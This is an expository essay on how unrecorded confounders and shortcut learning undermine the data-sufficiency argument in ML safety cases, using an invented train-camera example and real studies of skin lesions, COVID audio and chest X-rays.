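# Unrecorded confounders in the data argument of a safety case

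## Confounders, metadata and the argument that data are sufficient

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. When that property is safety, the argument is called a safety case. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025). A neural network is trained by adjusting it until its outputs match the labels that people have attached to thousands of examples. These examples replace hand-written rules and serve as the specification, so the safety case must also include a data sufficiency case, which argues that the examples are good enough for the safety requirements.

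The data argument's weak point is that a network can learn something other than what its developers meant to teach. If an incidental feature of the examples correlates with the label, the network may rely on that feature and still pass its tests.

### Confounders and shortcuts

In machine learning, a confounder is a variable that is visible in the input and associated with the label in the data set, but whose association with the label may not hold in operation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The hospital was the confounder, because some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others and the network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan.

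A confounder must meet every condition in the definition. The name of the person who labelled a scan might correlate closely with the label, but nothing in the image reveals it, so no model can use it. The shadow of pneumonia on a lung also correlates with the label, but it will do so in every hospital, so it is the evidence the model is meant to use.

Causal inference uses "confounder" more strictly. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) propose reserving the word for a variable that is fixed before the exposure under study and belongs to some minimal set of variables that an analyst must adjust for to remove bias from the estimated effect of that exposure. An image classifier estimates no such effect, so association with the label is enough here. In causal work, association is not enough because adjusting for some associated variables adds bias.

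A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from a confounder in place of the intended evidence. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends using "shortcut" for both the rule and the confounder, and leaving "confounder" to the causal literature. Separate terms are more useful in a safety case, because a confounder in the data does not always produce a shortcut in the model. One model may ignore a confounder that the next model, trained on the same data, exploits.

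The same survey traces these associations to two origins. Some exist in the world; for example, waterbirds tend to appear in front of water. Others come from the way people gathered the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The second kind is harder for a safety case to address. An ornithologist can predict that water will appear behind ducks, but predicting the signature requires knowing how the pictures reached the data set.

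Metadata are the recorded facts about each sample other than the input and the label, such as site, device, date or weather. A confounder for which the data set has no metadata column is an unrecorded confounder, whether or not anyone has thought of it. For example, a camera's manufacturer can be missing from the metadata but detectable from the pixels. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether the manufacturer could be predicted from the internal representations of networks that other groups had trained for general image recognition. They hid 95% of every image so that the subject of the photograph would not help. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was above 20% for every network trained on images paired with text, and above 30% for some. Those rates are modest, but the networks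 had not been trained to tell cameras apart, and only 5% of each image was visible. According to the same paper, most image data sets do not include the tags in which a camera records its make and settings.

### What the safety case has to claim

The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard for assurance cases, *Systems and software engineering*, separates an argument into parts. A claim is an assertion about the system, for example that a detector finds people on a railway track in time for the train to brake. Evidence is a tangible item that supports a claim, such as a test report. Inferences connect evidence to claims. Assumptions are statements taken as given, and they limit where the claim holds.

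Much of that limit comes from the operational design domain, the conditions for which developers specify the system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, excludes pictures taken in heavy snowfall from its training data because such weather is outside the domain. The domain narrows the search for confounders, since a variable that cannot change within it can do no harm there. But it usually describes a vehicle's surroundings and can omit the vehicle's equipment. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, warn that lenses, image filters and buffering may differ between the training set-up and the target vehicle, and that a trained function can come to depend on these hidden features.

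Paterson and colleagues split data sufficiency into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Their worked example of a road-sign detector shows how easily an argument can miss a confounder introduced by the camera. The pictures come from a different camera than the one on the vehicle, and the argument accepts them because the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution. That comparison addresses whether the pictures are clear enough, but not whether the camera differed between pictures with a sign and pictures without.

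### An invented example: the camera on the train

The following example is invented, and later sections reuse it. A railway wants a camera on the front of its trains to detect people on the track. The project collects 10,000 images, half of them with a person. Nobody can photograph real trespassers in front of real trains to order, so the project stages those scenes with actors, and for the staged sessions it uses newly delivered camera units. Most pictures of empty track come from routine runs, on trains that still carry the old units. A few sessions and runs break the pattern:

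| | New camera units | Old camera units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the track | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| No person | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |

The project records the weather, time and place of each image and balances all three, so that rain, dusk or a given stretch of line is as common in images with a person as in images without one. Nobody records which camera unit took the picture. The new units sharpen images slightly differently from the old ones, a difference no human viewer notices.

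Suppose a model learns to use only this image signature and reports a person whenever the signature is that of a new unit. On the project's data it finds 4,500 of the 5,000 people, or 90%, and raises a false alarm on 10% of the empty scenes. On a fleet with old units it finds nobody. This failure would be hard to notice, because almost every frame in service shows empty track and a detector that never reports a person is right about nearly all of them. On a fleet with new units the same model would report a person in every frame, so the railway would discover the fault on the first morning.

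Most of these elements have real counterparts. The case study in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) comes from safe.trAIn, a German research project that aims at a safety case for a driverless regional train in an open environment. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a public data set of 12,205 frames from a camera on a locomotive, with amateur actors playing the people on the track. All the frames come from one camera model and a single day in April 2024, and the train always moved away from the actors for their safety. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the public rail data sets with staged scenes, and also lists sets that have none. A developer who took every image of a person from RailGoerl24 and every empty scene from somewhere else would make camera, date and place correlate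 perfectly with the label.

The invented numbers nevertheless give a rather strong association. Cramér's V, a measure of association between two categorical variables that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.8 for the table above. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured 0.047 between image class and compression settings in the standard ImageNet collection, and 0.255 between subject and camera settings in a large sample of captioned web photographs. These values are only loosely comparable because the data sets have different numbers of categories, but the gap is wide. Ordinary web collection seems to produce weaker associations than a project in which one team stages all the positives.

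### Why a random split hides the camera unit

Developers normally shuffle their images, train the model on most of them and measure its performance on the rest. Testing on these unseen images detects a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because shuffling gives the training and test sets the same mix of confounders.

In the train example, a random fifth of the data is 2,000 images. About 1,000 of them show a person, and about 900 of those come from new units, though chance moves that share by a percentage point or so. The model that relies only on the camera signature therefore scores close to 90% on the test images, as it did in training, and the matching scores look like proof that it has learned something general. A larger test set drawn in the same way would only bring the score closer to 90%.

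The test set contains evidence of the fault. About 100 of the test images with a person come from old units, and the model misses the person in every one. Sorting the test images by camera unit would quickly reveal this. Without the camera unit column, the misses are scattered across every weather, hour and place, and they look like the ordinary errors of an imperfect detector.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general point with a toy problem, in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the shapes changed places, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all distinguish stars from moons equally well in the original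 pictures, so no test on pictures from the same source can show which rule the network uses. A test can show whether the network uses shape or location only if it breaks the association between them, and someone must think of location before they can build that test.

Stojnić and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect with photographs. They recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 combinations of compression settings, assigned one combination to each class of object, and varied how often an image received the settings of its own class. As the association grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images that had been treated the same way and fell on the original test images. Weak associations caused no noticeable drop, so a confounder in the data does not necessarily harm a model. But a developer who had only the treated images would have seen accuracy rise while the model was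 getting worse on the originals.

*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a confounder that was not introduced deliberately, in a public benchmark of children's chest X-rays with an official test set. In the training pool, properties of the image files are nearly enough on their own to predict the diagnosis, but the same predictor fails on the official test set. The two sets differ measurably. A classifier guessing which set an image came from scored 0.697, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.542 for the study's own split of the training pool. Researchers commonly pool all the released images and reshuffle them, which can remove this difference and make the file properties predictive in their test set as well.

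Burton and colleagues therefore ask for separate arguments that the training data and the test data are sufficient, and they expect a test set to contain biases similar to those of the training set. One remedy is to split the data by a known variable. Bätz and colleagues split their 2,500 railway images by geography, so that no place appears on both sides and a network gains nothing from recognising a particular station. In the invented example, a geographical split would not help if every stretch of line had both staged sessions with new units and routine runs with old ones, because each side would still have the same 90% and 10%. A split by camera unit would expose the shortcut immediately, but the project's data has no column for camera unit.

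### Three states of knowledge

How a safety case can deal with a confounder depends on whether the people making the case recorded the variable, suspected it without recording it, or never thought of it. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* makes a similar distinction in epidemiology, between confounders that went unmeasured because of the limits of a registry and confounders that the investigator cannot identify at all.

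If a confounder is recorded, developers can support the argument with direct evidence. They can measure the confounder's association with the label, rebalance the data and report performance separately for each value. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests models on a balanced subset, in which label and confounder are uncorrelated, and on an inverted one, in which 95% of the images show combinations that were rare in training. A model that ignores the confounder performs similarly on both. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* presents a test of whether a model's predictions depend on a confounder. All of these methods require a value of the confounder for each sample, as do the dataset audits that compare metadata columns with labels.

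A project can act on a confounder that it suspects but hasn't recorded. If a technician remembers that the staged sessions used the new cameras, for example, the project can look for the workshop's fitting log and fill in the missing column, or photograph a few hundred actors with old units. If neither is possible, it can state the gap as an explicit assumption in the safety case or restrict the operational design domain to trains whose cameras it has tested. It is easiest to act before collecting the data. Tagiew and colleagues got their actors to agree to leave faces unaltered, because blurring would have marked exactly the frames with people in them and a network could have learned to detect the blur. Authors often don't take even the first step of naming a suspected confounder. The commentary *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* reports that only 34 of 87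 articles in one sample of observational studies named specific variables that might have confounded their results.

When nobody has thought of a variable, the metadata have no column for it, so nobody can test whether it is a confounder. The camera unit is such a variable until the technician mentions it, and the clean results for weather, time and place give nobody a reason to ask him. No evidence would support a claim that the data contain no such confounder. The safety case can still make claims about how people searched for confounders, how many they probably missed, how much harm one could do if it exists, and how soon operation would reveal it.

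## What a metadata audit measures and what it cannot see

Before anyone trains a model, an audit can quantify the risk that it will use a recorded variable as a shortcut. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents one such procedure, G-AUDIT, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT extends the method for medical images in *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023). Both methods score each metadata column separately on two properties. Utility is how much knowing the column's value reveals about the label, and detectability is how well a model could infer that value from the input. A column that scores high on both is a candidate shortcut.

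### Utility

The audit needs three things for every sample: the input X, the label Y and the attributes A, which are the metadata columns. The utility of an attribute is its mutual information with the label:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, the uncertainty about it before anything else is known, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. If the label has two values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy in bits is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when the two values are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. Computing utility doesn't require training a model, because utility depends only on two columns of a table, the label and the attribute.

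In the invented railway data set, half of the images show a person, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Because the project balanced weather, time and place, knowing any one of them leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty, and each has a utility of 0 bits. The camera unit predicts the label correctly for 90% of the images. Knowing it would reduce the uncertainty to H(0.1), or 0.47 bits, so its utility is 0.53 bits. The audit never computes this figure because the table has no column for the camera unit.

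Raw mutual information tends to be higher for columns with many categories. A column of unique image numbers would score the full 1 bit, because each number occurs once and so has only one label, but it would not help predict the label of a new image. Drenkow and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance and rescale the result so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1. The camera unit would still score about 0.53 on that scale, because camera and label each have an entropy of exactly 1 bit.

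### Detectability

High utility does no harm if the input contains no information about the attribute, so the auditors train a separate model to predict the attribute A from the input X. They divide the data set into folds, train on all folds but one, predict the attribute for the held-out fold, and repeat until every sample has a prediction Â from a model that was not trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the true and predicted values, MI(A;Â), rescaled in the same way as utility.

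The label can contaminate this measurement. Suppose the camera units left no trace in the railway images. A model asked to predict the unit could learn to recognise people and answer "new unit" whenever it saw someone. It would be right 90% of the time, and MI(A;Â) would be 0.53 bits even though the attribute is invisible in the images. Pavlak and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They invented an artifact and assigned it at random to unaltered skin images, but more often to those with one diagnosis than the other. Where the association with the diagnosis was reasonably strong, models predicted the non-existent artifact well above chance.

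The remedy is to condition on Y by measuring how well the model predicts the attribute among samples that share a label. In the railway example, a model that only recognises people gives the same output for every image with a person. Within that group, its output provides no information about the camera, so the score falls from 0.53 bits to 0. When Pavlak and colleagues conditioned on the diagnosis, every 95% confidence interval for the invented artifact included zero.

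Data AUDIT conditions on the label by computing the conditional mutual information, MI(A;Â|Y). G-AUDIT trains a separate predictor for each value of the label and pools the predictions, which can let the label inflate the detectability score again. If the images carry no trace of which camera took them, the predictor trained on images with people will always predict "new", the one trained on empty scenes will always predict "old", and the pooled predictions will again score 0.53 bits. An auditor can avoid this by computing the score within each label group, as Data AUDIT does, or by giving both cameras equal weight when training each predictor. The effect cannot explain a high detectability score for an attribute with little utility, because the label then reveals little about the attribute.

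Conditioning on the label is right only when the label affects the input, as when a person on the track changes the picture. When the label depends on the input, conditioning can create an association that does not otherwise exist. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of predicting death from patient records, where trauma wounds and a disease each raise the risk. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had the disease, even if the two are unrelated among all patients. An auditor who conditioned on death would therefore find wounds partly detectable from measurements of the disease. The auditors use the unconditioned MI(A;Â) for such data.

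The method can find attributes that people can't see. Pavlak and colleagues added progressively weaker random noise to images, going below the level that people can perceive. They measured how well the predictor separated two groups using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 1.0 at a noise level of 0.05, 0.71 at 0.01 and close to chance at 0.001. The method might therefore detect a difference in sharpening that no viewer notices.

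A low score is weaker evidence, because MI(A;Â) can only understate how much the input reveals about the attribute. A poor predictor, or one given degraded input, will miss traces that another model could use. Drenkow and colleagues shrank every skin image to 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking the railway images in the same way might remove the cameras' sharpening signature, which a detector running at full resolution could still use. It seems prudent to give the audit's predictor the same input as the safety-critical model.

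### The skin-lesion audit

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, with the labels reduced to malignant and benign. The table gives their scores on the adjusted scale, so the utilities are not in bits.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
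| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The highest-ranking attributes describe how the images came about and say nothing about the patient. An audit limited to sex and skin colour would have found almost no association with the label. Skin colour is moderately detectable, but a model gains nothing by using it to guess the diagnosis in this data set. (The zero does not show that a model would work equally well on every skin colour, which is a separate matter.)

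Even the top utilities look small. A balanced two-valued attribute with a utility of 0.05 matches the label about 63% of the time, compared with 90% for the railway cameras. Drenkow and colleagues warn that the size of a utility is hard to compare across data sets, and their calibration with an artificial watermark suggests that even these utilities could lower a model's AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case.

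The ranking has some experimental support. Pavlak and colleagues inserted artificial artifacts into skin images in 36 combinations of artifact and strength of association, and their test correctly identified 32 of them as visible. The four misses all involved very light image compression, which barely affected the models trained on those images. Among artifacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to harm the trained models more, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.80.

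The scores cannot distinguish a confounder from legitimate evidence, since a real symptom is also useful and detectable. Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to domain experts. When Pavlak and colleagues ranked the attributes of HAM10000, another public collection of skin images, they set aside age, sex and location on the body as clinically relevant. The images came from two sites, and data source ranked highest among the remaining attributes, followed by skin tone and the presence of a ruler and of marking ink.

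### What the columns leave out

Utility and detectability are both calculated from recorded values of A, so rulers and ink could appear in the HAM10000 ranking only because somebody had noted which images contained them. G-AUDIT is guaranteed to examine every sample, as Drenkow and colleagues point out, but it cannot assess an attribute that nobody recorded.

An audit can also miss a confounder that the recorded columns jointly determine. Suppose the railway stages its scenes with people for northbound trains in the morning and southbound trains in the afternoon, while its routine runs are southbound in the morning and northbound in the afternoon. Half of the morning images and half of the northbound images show a person, so time of day and direction each have a utility of 0 bits, but together they determine the label. The sun is to the right of the train in every staged scene and to the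 left in every routine run, so a model could learn to predict the label from the shadows. G-AUDIT assumes that a real relationship between an attribute and the label will appear as mutual information above zero. Statisticians call this the faithfulness assumption, and the railway's schedule violates it.

An auditor who suspects such a combination can merge the two columns into one and compute its utility, which here would be 1 bit. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten columns already form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and finer categories contain fewer images each. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (Shao, 2026), a short workshop paper on language benchmarks, acknowledges the same limitation in its hand-designed metadata features. Shao also constructed a benchmark on which shuffling the evidence among the questions did not change the full system's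 accuracy. The metadata result for the same benchmark was moderately reassuring, as metadata alone achieved only 64% of the full system's accuracy.

Missing values also limit an audit's coverage. In the ISIC audit, Drenkow and colleagues excluded every image that was missing any attribute, so the scores describe only images with complete metadata. Those images may come disproportionately from particular clinics or cameras.

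In the railway example, excluding incomplete rows could remove all evidence of the confounder. Suppose the new camera units write a serial number into each image file and the old units leave the field blank, so half of the camera column is empty. If the auditor drops the incomplete rows, only the 5,000 images from new units remain. When the auditor then reduces the serial numbers to the type of unit, the column has a single value and its utility is 0 bits. If the auditor instead treats "missing" as a value, the column's utility is 0.53 bits.

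Drenkow and colleagues also audited 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death. Many of the most detectable potential shortcuts were indicators that a measurement was missing. For example, a missing temperature appeared in the input as a negative placeholder, which any model could pick up.

### Why the recorded data cannot settle the question

A better statistic would not remove the basic limit. Two railways could deliver the same 10,000 images, with the same labels and the same entries for weather, time and place. The first, the mixed railway, is the one described so far, with old and new camera units. The second, the adaptive railway, has one type of camera throughout. Its image processor sharpens more strongly when something upright stands between the rails, and it does so in 90% of the frames with a person and 10% of the empty ones.

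A model may reasonably use the signature on the adaptive railway, where it will go on tracking people in service. On the mixed railway, the signature depends on which trains happened to carry which cameras, so a model that uses it will fail when that changes. Any audit is calculated from the images, labels and columns, which are identical for the two railways, so its result must be identical too. A camera column would distinguish them, because it would have two values on the mixed railway and only one on the adaptive railway. Even then, whether the association will last depends on the railway's plans for its fleet, which no column of a past data set contains.

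Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give a formal version of this argument. They consider data merged from several environments, meaning sources or conditions between which some associations vary while the causal mechanism stays the same. A feature is invariant if it is a direct cause of the label, and spurious if it is merely associated with it. Their example has two features and a label, each with two values, and it corresponds to images of handwritten digits in red or green, with digit shape and colour as the two features. In 10,000 samples, the expected counts would be:

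| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| Shape does not match | 2,125 | 375 |

Two different processes produce exactly this table. In the first, shape determines the label with 75% reliability in both environments, while colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label with 85% reliability in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the environments are merged in equal parts, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% under either process. Relying on colour is therefore a shortcut under the first process and correct under the second. A record of each sample's environment would make the processes easy to tell apart, because only the feature that determines the label is equally reliable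 in both environments.

Lin and colleagues' theorem extends this beyond the example. For any distribution of inputs and labels that arises in the way they describe, a different process exists that yields the same distribution but has a different set of invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process. The result rests on these conditions:

- The data come from several environments, and nobody recorded which sample came from which.
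- The learner has only inputs and labels, with no further assumption about which features are invariant.
- The label is a function of its direct causes and independent noise, and the input preserves all the information in both the invariant and the spurious features. Lin and colleagues say that other causal structures could take the place of this one, which matters here because a person on the track causes the picture and not the other way round.
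- The spurious features and the label have a non-zero joint distribution, which the theorem writes as P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0.

They also tested the argument by training networks on two sets of digit images, with shape as the invariant feature in one set and colour in the other. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The table shows accuracy on those images, where guessing would give 50%.

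| Training method | Environments given? | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failures gives extra weight to samples that a simpler model gets wrong, and environment inference guesses the environments from an ordinary model's errors. Both methods rely on an assumption about what a shortcut looks like. Environment inference works when that assumption fits the data but performs far below chance when it does not. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment, does well on both data sets because it receives the missing column.

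Searching for unrecorded confounders can still be useful under the theorem, but a search that uses only inputs and labels must assume something about how confounders differ from real evidence. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly. A safety case that relies on such a search would need to state the assumption and justify it.

### When a recorded attribute stands in for an unrecorded one

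The search becomes easier if a recorded column carries some information about the missing one. Lin and colleagues propose inferring the environments from variables that often come with the data, such as time or location. If all 500 images of people taken by old units came from two days, grouping the railway images by date would show that the link between the sharpening signature and the presence of people reverses on those days, even if nobody had thought of the camera.

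The ISIC audit contains a real case of this kind. The height and width of a picture have no medical meaning, but Drenkow and colleagues interpret them as proxies for the type of camera or the clinic. They had resized all the images to the same dimensions before passing them to the audit's model, so the model could not get the original dimensions directly. The detectability scores were still high, which indicates that the original format had left other traces. Dimensions, file size and compression settings are available for almost any image file, so an auditor can include them all with little effort. They may reveal differences between devices that nobody thought to record.

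How much a proxy helps depends on how closely it follows the missing variable. Suppose sharper images make larger files, so that 95% of images from new units are above the median file size and 95% from old units are below it. If file size is related to the label only through the camera, it matches the label 86% of the time and has a utility of 0.42 bits, close to the camera's 0.53. If both figures are 60%, the match with the label drops to 58% and the utility to 0.02 bits, which an auditor might easily dismiss. A proxy linked to the label only through the confounder can never have a higher utility than the confounder, so a low score for the proxy puts no upper limit on the confounder's utility.

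An attribute that scores high in a metadata audit may not be the cause of the problem. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,888 electrocardiograms from one site, recorded on two devices. On one device 82% of the recordings were normal, compared with 29% on the other. A metadata audit would give the device a high utility, and the obvious interpretation would be that a model might learn the electronic signature of the hardware.

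To measure how far a model relied on the device, Mussabayeva and colleagues fitted two simple classifiers to the output of an unchanged network called ECGFounder. They trained one, the exposed classifier, on the original data, in which device and diagnosis were associated. They trained the other, a control, on the same recordings, weighted to remove the association. They then tested both on held-out recordings, weighted first to reproduce the original association and then to reverse it, and recorded how much each classifier's AUC fell. The exposed classifier's AUC fell by 0.023 more than the control's, which they attribute to reliance on signals associated with the device.

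They then repeated the test with a classifier that received only the patient's age, sex and the year of recording. Its excess loss was 0.061, more than twice as large, although without the heart signal it could not have detected any trace of the hardware. In this data set, the device column also reflects the recording period, the clinical workflow and the mix of patients. Mussabayeva and colleagues conclude that the association comes largely from patient mix and workflow, but they do not claim to have isolated the effect of the hardware.

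The same experiments show that detectability is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. Among recordings with the same diagnosis, the device could be predicted with an AUC of 0.96 from ECGFounder's output and 0.90 from that of a second network, CLEF-Small. Yet the classifier built on CLEF-Small had the larger excess loss, at 0.060. Pavlak and colleagues found a closer relation between detectability and damage, but they had inserted the artifacts themselves, so nothing else varied with the artifacts. Mussabayeva and colleagues found no measurable reliance for a pair of devices that had almost no association with diagnosis, which supports using utility as an initial screen.

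Mistaking the proxy for the cause can lead to the wrong repair. When Mussabayeva and colleagues removed the component of CLEF-Small's output most associated with the device, the excess loss fell by 63%. But ordinary performance also fell by 0.039 AUC, well over the 0.01 limit they had set, because the component also carried information about the diagnosis. In the railway example, an engineer who saw a high utility for file size might recompress the images until scenes with and without people had the same file sizes. The utility of file size would drop to 0, but the difference in sharpening could remain in the pixels, and the next audit would no longer flag it.

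## Finding unrecorded confounders in the data itself

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained classifiers to detect the infection from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) counted 93 papers with encouraging results by July 2022, 44 of which reported performance above 0.90. They then ran a much larger study as part of the UK government's pandemic response. They found one confounder using the study's metadata, then searched for others that the metadata did not cover.

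### The UK audio study

The study's 67,842 participants all had a laboratory (PCR) test result, and 23,514 of them had tested positive. Volunteers joined between March 2021 and March 2022, through a random population survey or the national testing service, NHS Test and Trace. They recorded a set sentence, sharp breaths and forced coughs. The researchers linked these recordings to metadata such as age, gender, location and symptoms.

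When Coppock and colleagues split the participants at random, their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846 from the spoken sentence alone. The way people joined the study could explain most of that score. The great majority of people in Test and Trace took a test because they had symptoms, so symptoms and infection were closely associated among the participants:

| Share of all participants | Tested positive | Tested negative |
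|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| No symptoms | 1.3% | 47.8% |

A rule that ignores the audio and calls everyone with symptoms infected has an AUC of 0.85 on these figures, about the same as the classifier, so the classifier could have reached its score by detecting whether a person sounded ill. In an illustrative general population with 2% of people infected, the same rule has an AUC of only 0.73.

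Splitting the data by time or place did not reveal the problem. After training on a different part of the data, the classifier scored 0.818 on people who joined after November 2021. It scored 0.800 on a test set with locations, ethnic groups and first languages kept out of training. Most people in those test sets had also volunteered after taking a test because they felt ill.

Matching did reveal the confounding. Coppock and colleagues grouped participants who shared the same recruitment channel, ten-year age band, gender and answers on six symptom variables. Within each group they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, which left 907 of each. The matched variables could therefore no longer help predict infection, and the AUC fell to 0.619. Part of this drop reflects the loss of genuine evidence, since COVID-19 does cause coughs. But the researchers were looking for a sound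 that people could not report in a questionnaire, and little evidence of one remained after matching.

The remaining 0.619 might come from such a sound, or from a confounder that nobody recorded. Matching cannot show which, because matching on a confounder requires its value for each person. Two people in the same group may still differ in a symptom they did not report or in the room where they made the recording. The researchers also looked at the 88 largest groups separately, and in 84 of them the confidence interval included 0.62. The remaining performance was therefore spread widely across the participants, as one would expect from a real effect of the infection, but also from a difference in background noise.

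### Using a model that is too weak for the task

Coppock and colleagues tried two exploratory methods on this remainder. The first uses a model that should be too simple to detect COVID-19. If the model still classifies a recording correctly, the recording may contain an easier clue, such as background noise.

To build the weak model, they described each recording by 6,373 standard acoustic measurements and compressed these into a few principal components, which are numbers that capture as much of the variation as possible. They calculated the components from uninfected participants only, so that the components would leave out most of any variation peculiar to infected people. They then trained a simple classifier on the first component, the first two, and so on. Using fewer components makes the classifier weaker.

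The researchers tested the weak model on telling coughs from laughs in a public collection of sounds, to find when it stopped being too weak to learn the real signal. They assumed that this task is easier than detecting COVID-19, so a model that fails at it could not have learned the real signal. The model passed 80% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) at 14 components, which they took as the limit.

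At each step up to that limit, they removed from the matched test set every recording that the weak model had classified correctly. They then tested their best classifier on the rest. Its balanced accuracy fell from about 0.60 to 0.51, where guessing gives 0.50. They interpreted the drop to mean that the classifier's remaining success had depended on recordings that contained a confounder.

That interpretation is open to doubt. Removing the recordings that one model gets right lowers another model's score whenever the two tend to succeed on the same recordings, which would also happen if both had detected a real effect of the infection. When the researchers continued past 14 components, the score fell below 0.50, which they attribute to only the difficult cases remaining. The argument therefore depends on the calibration, but a model that is poor at telling coughs from laughs might still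 be good at detecting a hoarse voice.

The same idea would work better on the invented railway data. An engineer could train a weak model on a few statistics of image texture, too few to recognise a person, and find that it predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. Removing the images it gets right from the 2,000 in the test set would leave about 100 images of people taken by old camera units and 100 of empty scenes taken by new ones. A detector that relies on the sharpening signature would get all 200 wrong, while one that recognises people would do as well on them as on the full test set. The engineer might not see what the 200 images have in common, but could ask where they came from.

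The method suits the railway example because sharpening is much simpler than the shape of a person. Given Lin and colleagues' theorem, the method must assume that confounders are simpler than real evidence. If a confounder is as complex as the target, a weak model will miss it.

### Replacing infected voices with uninfected ones

The second method is based on a different assumption, that a useful sign of COVID-19 should be rare among people who don't have it. For each infected person in the matched test set, Coppock and colleagues found the uninfected person whose recording was most similar and used that recording instead. Every recording in the test set then came from an uninfected person, but half were still labelled "infected".

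If a classifier detects something specific to the infection, its AUC should have fallen to 0.50 after the substitution. The AUC of a simpler classifier than the one above fell only from 0.60 to 0.55. The researchers attribute the remaining 0.05 to unmeasured confounders. However, a hoarse voice could produce the same result, because both COVID-19 and an ordinary cold can cause it. The researchers describe the results of both methods as suggestive but "not conclusive". Neither method identifies the confounder, so they could not go back and record it.

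### Chest drains

A person can sometimes identify an unrecorded confounder by looking at a model's mistakes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that detects pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. The network was trained on CXR14, a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients.

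A radiologist reviewed the network's false alarms and missed cases, and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to let the air out, so its presence means that someone has already diagnosed and treated the condition. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then looked at the pneumothorax cases in the test set and recorded which of them had a drain:

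| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | |

The overall figure is closer to the higher one because 80% of the cases had drains. The network did worst on untreated patients, who needed it most because a pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

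No analysis of the released metadata could have produced this table, because the metadata had no column for chest drains. CXR14 labels each image for 14 chest conditions, and a drain is a treatment. The drains were plainly visible in the images, but it took a radiologist to recognise them and know why they mattered.

The gap in performance does not prove that the network used the drain, because cases with drains might be easier to see for other reasons. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence from models trained on two chest X-ray collections. These models gave pneumothorax higher confidence scores when an image contained a drain, whether or not the patient had the condition.

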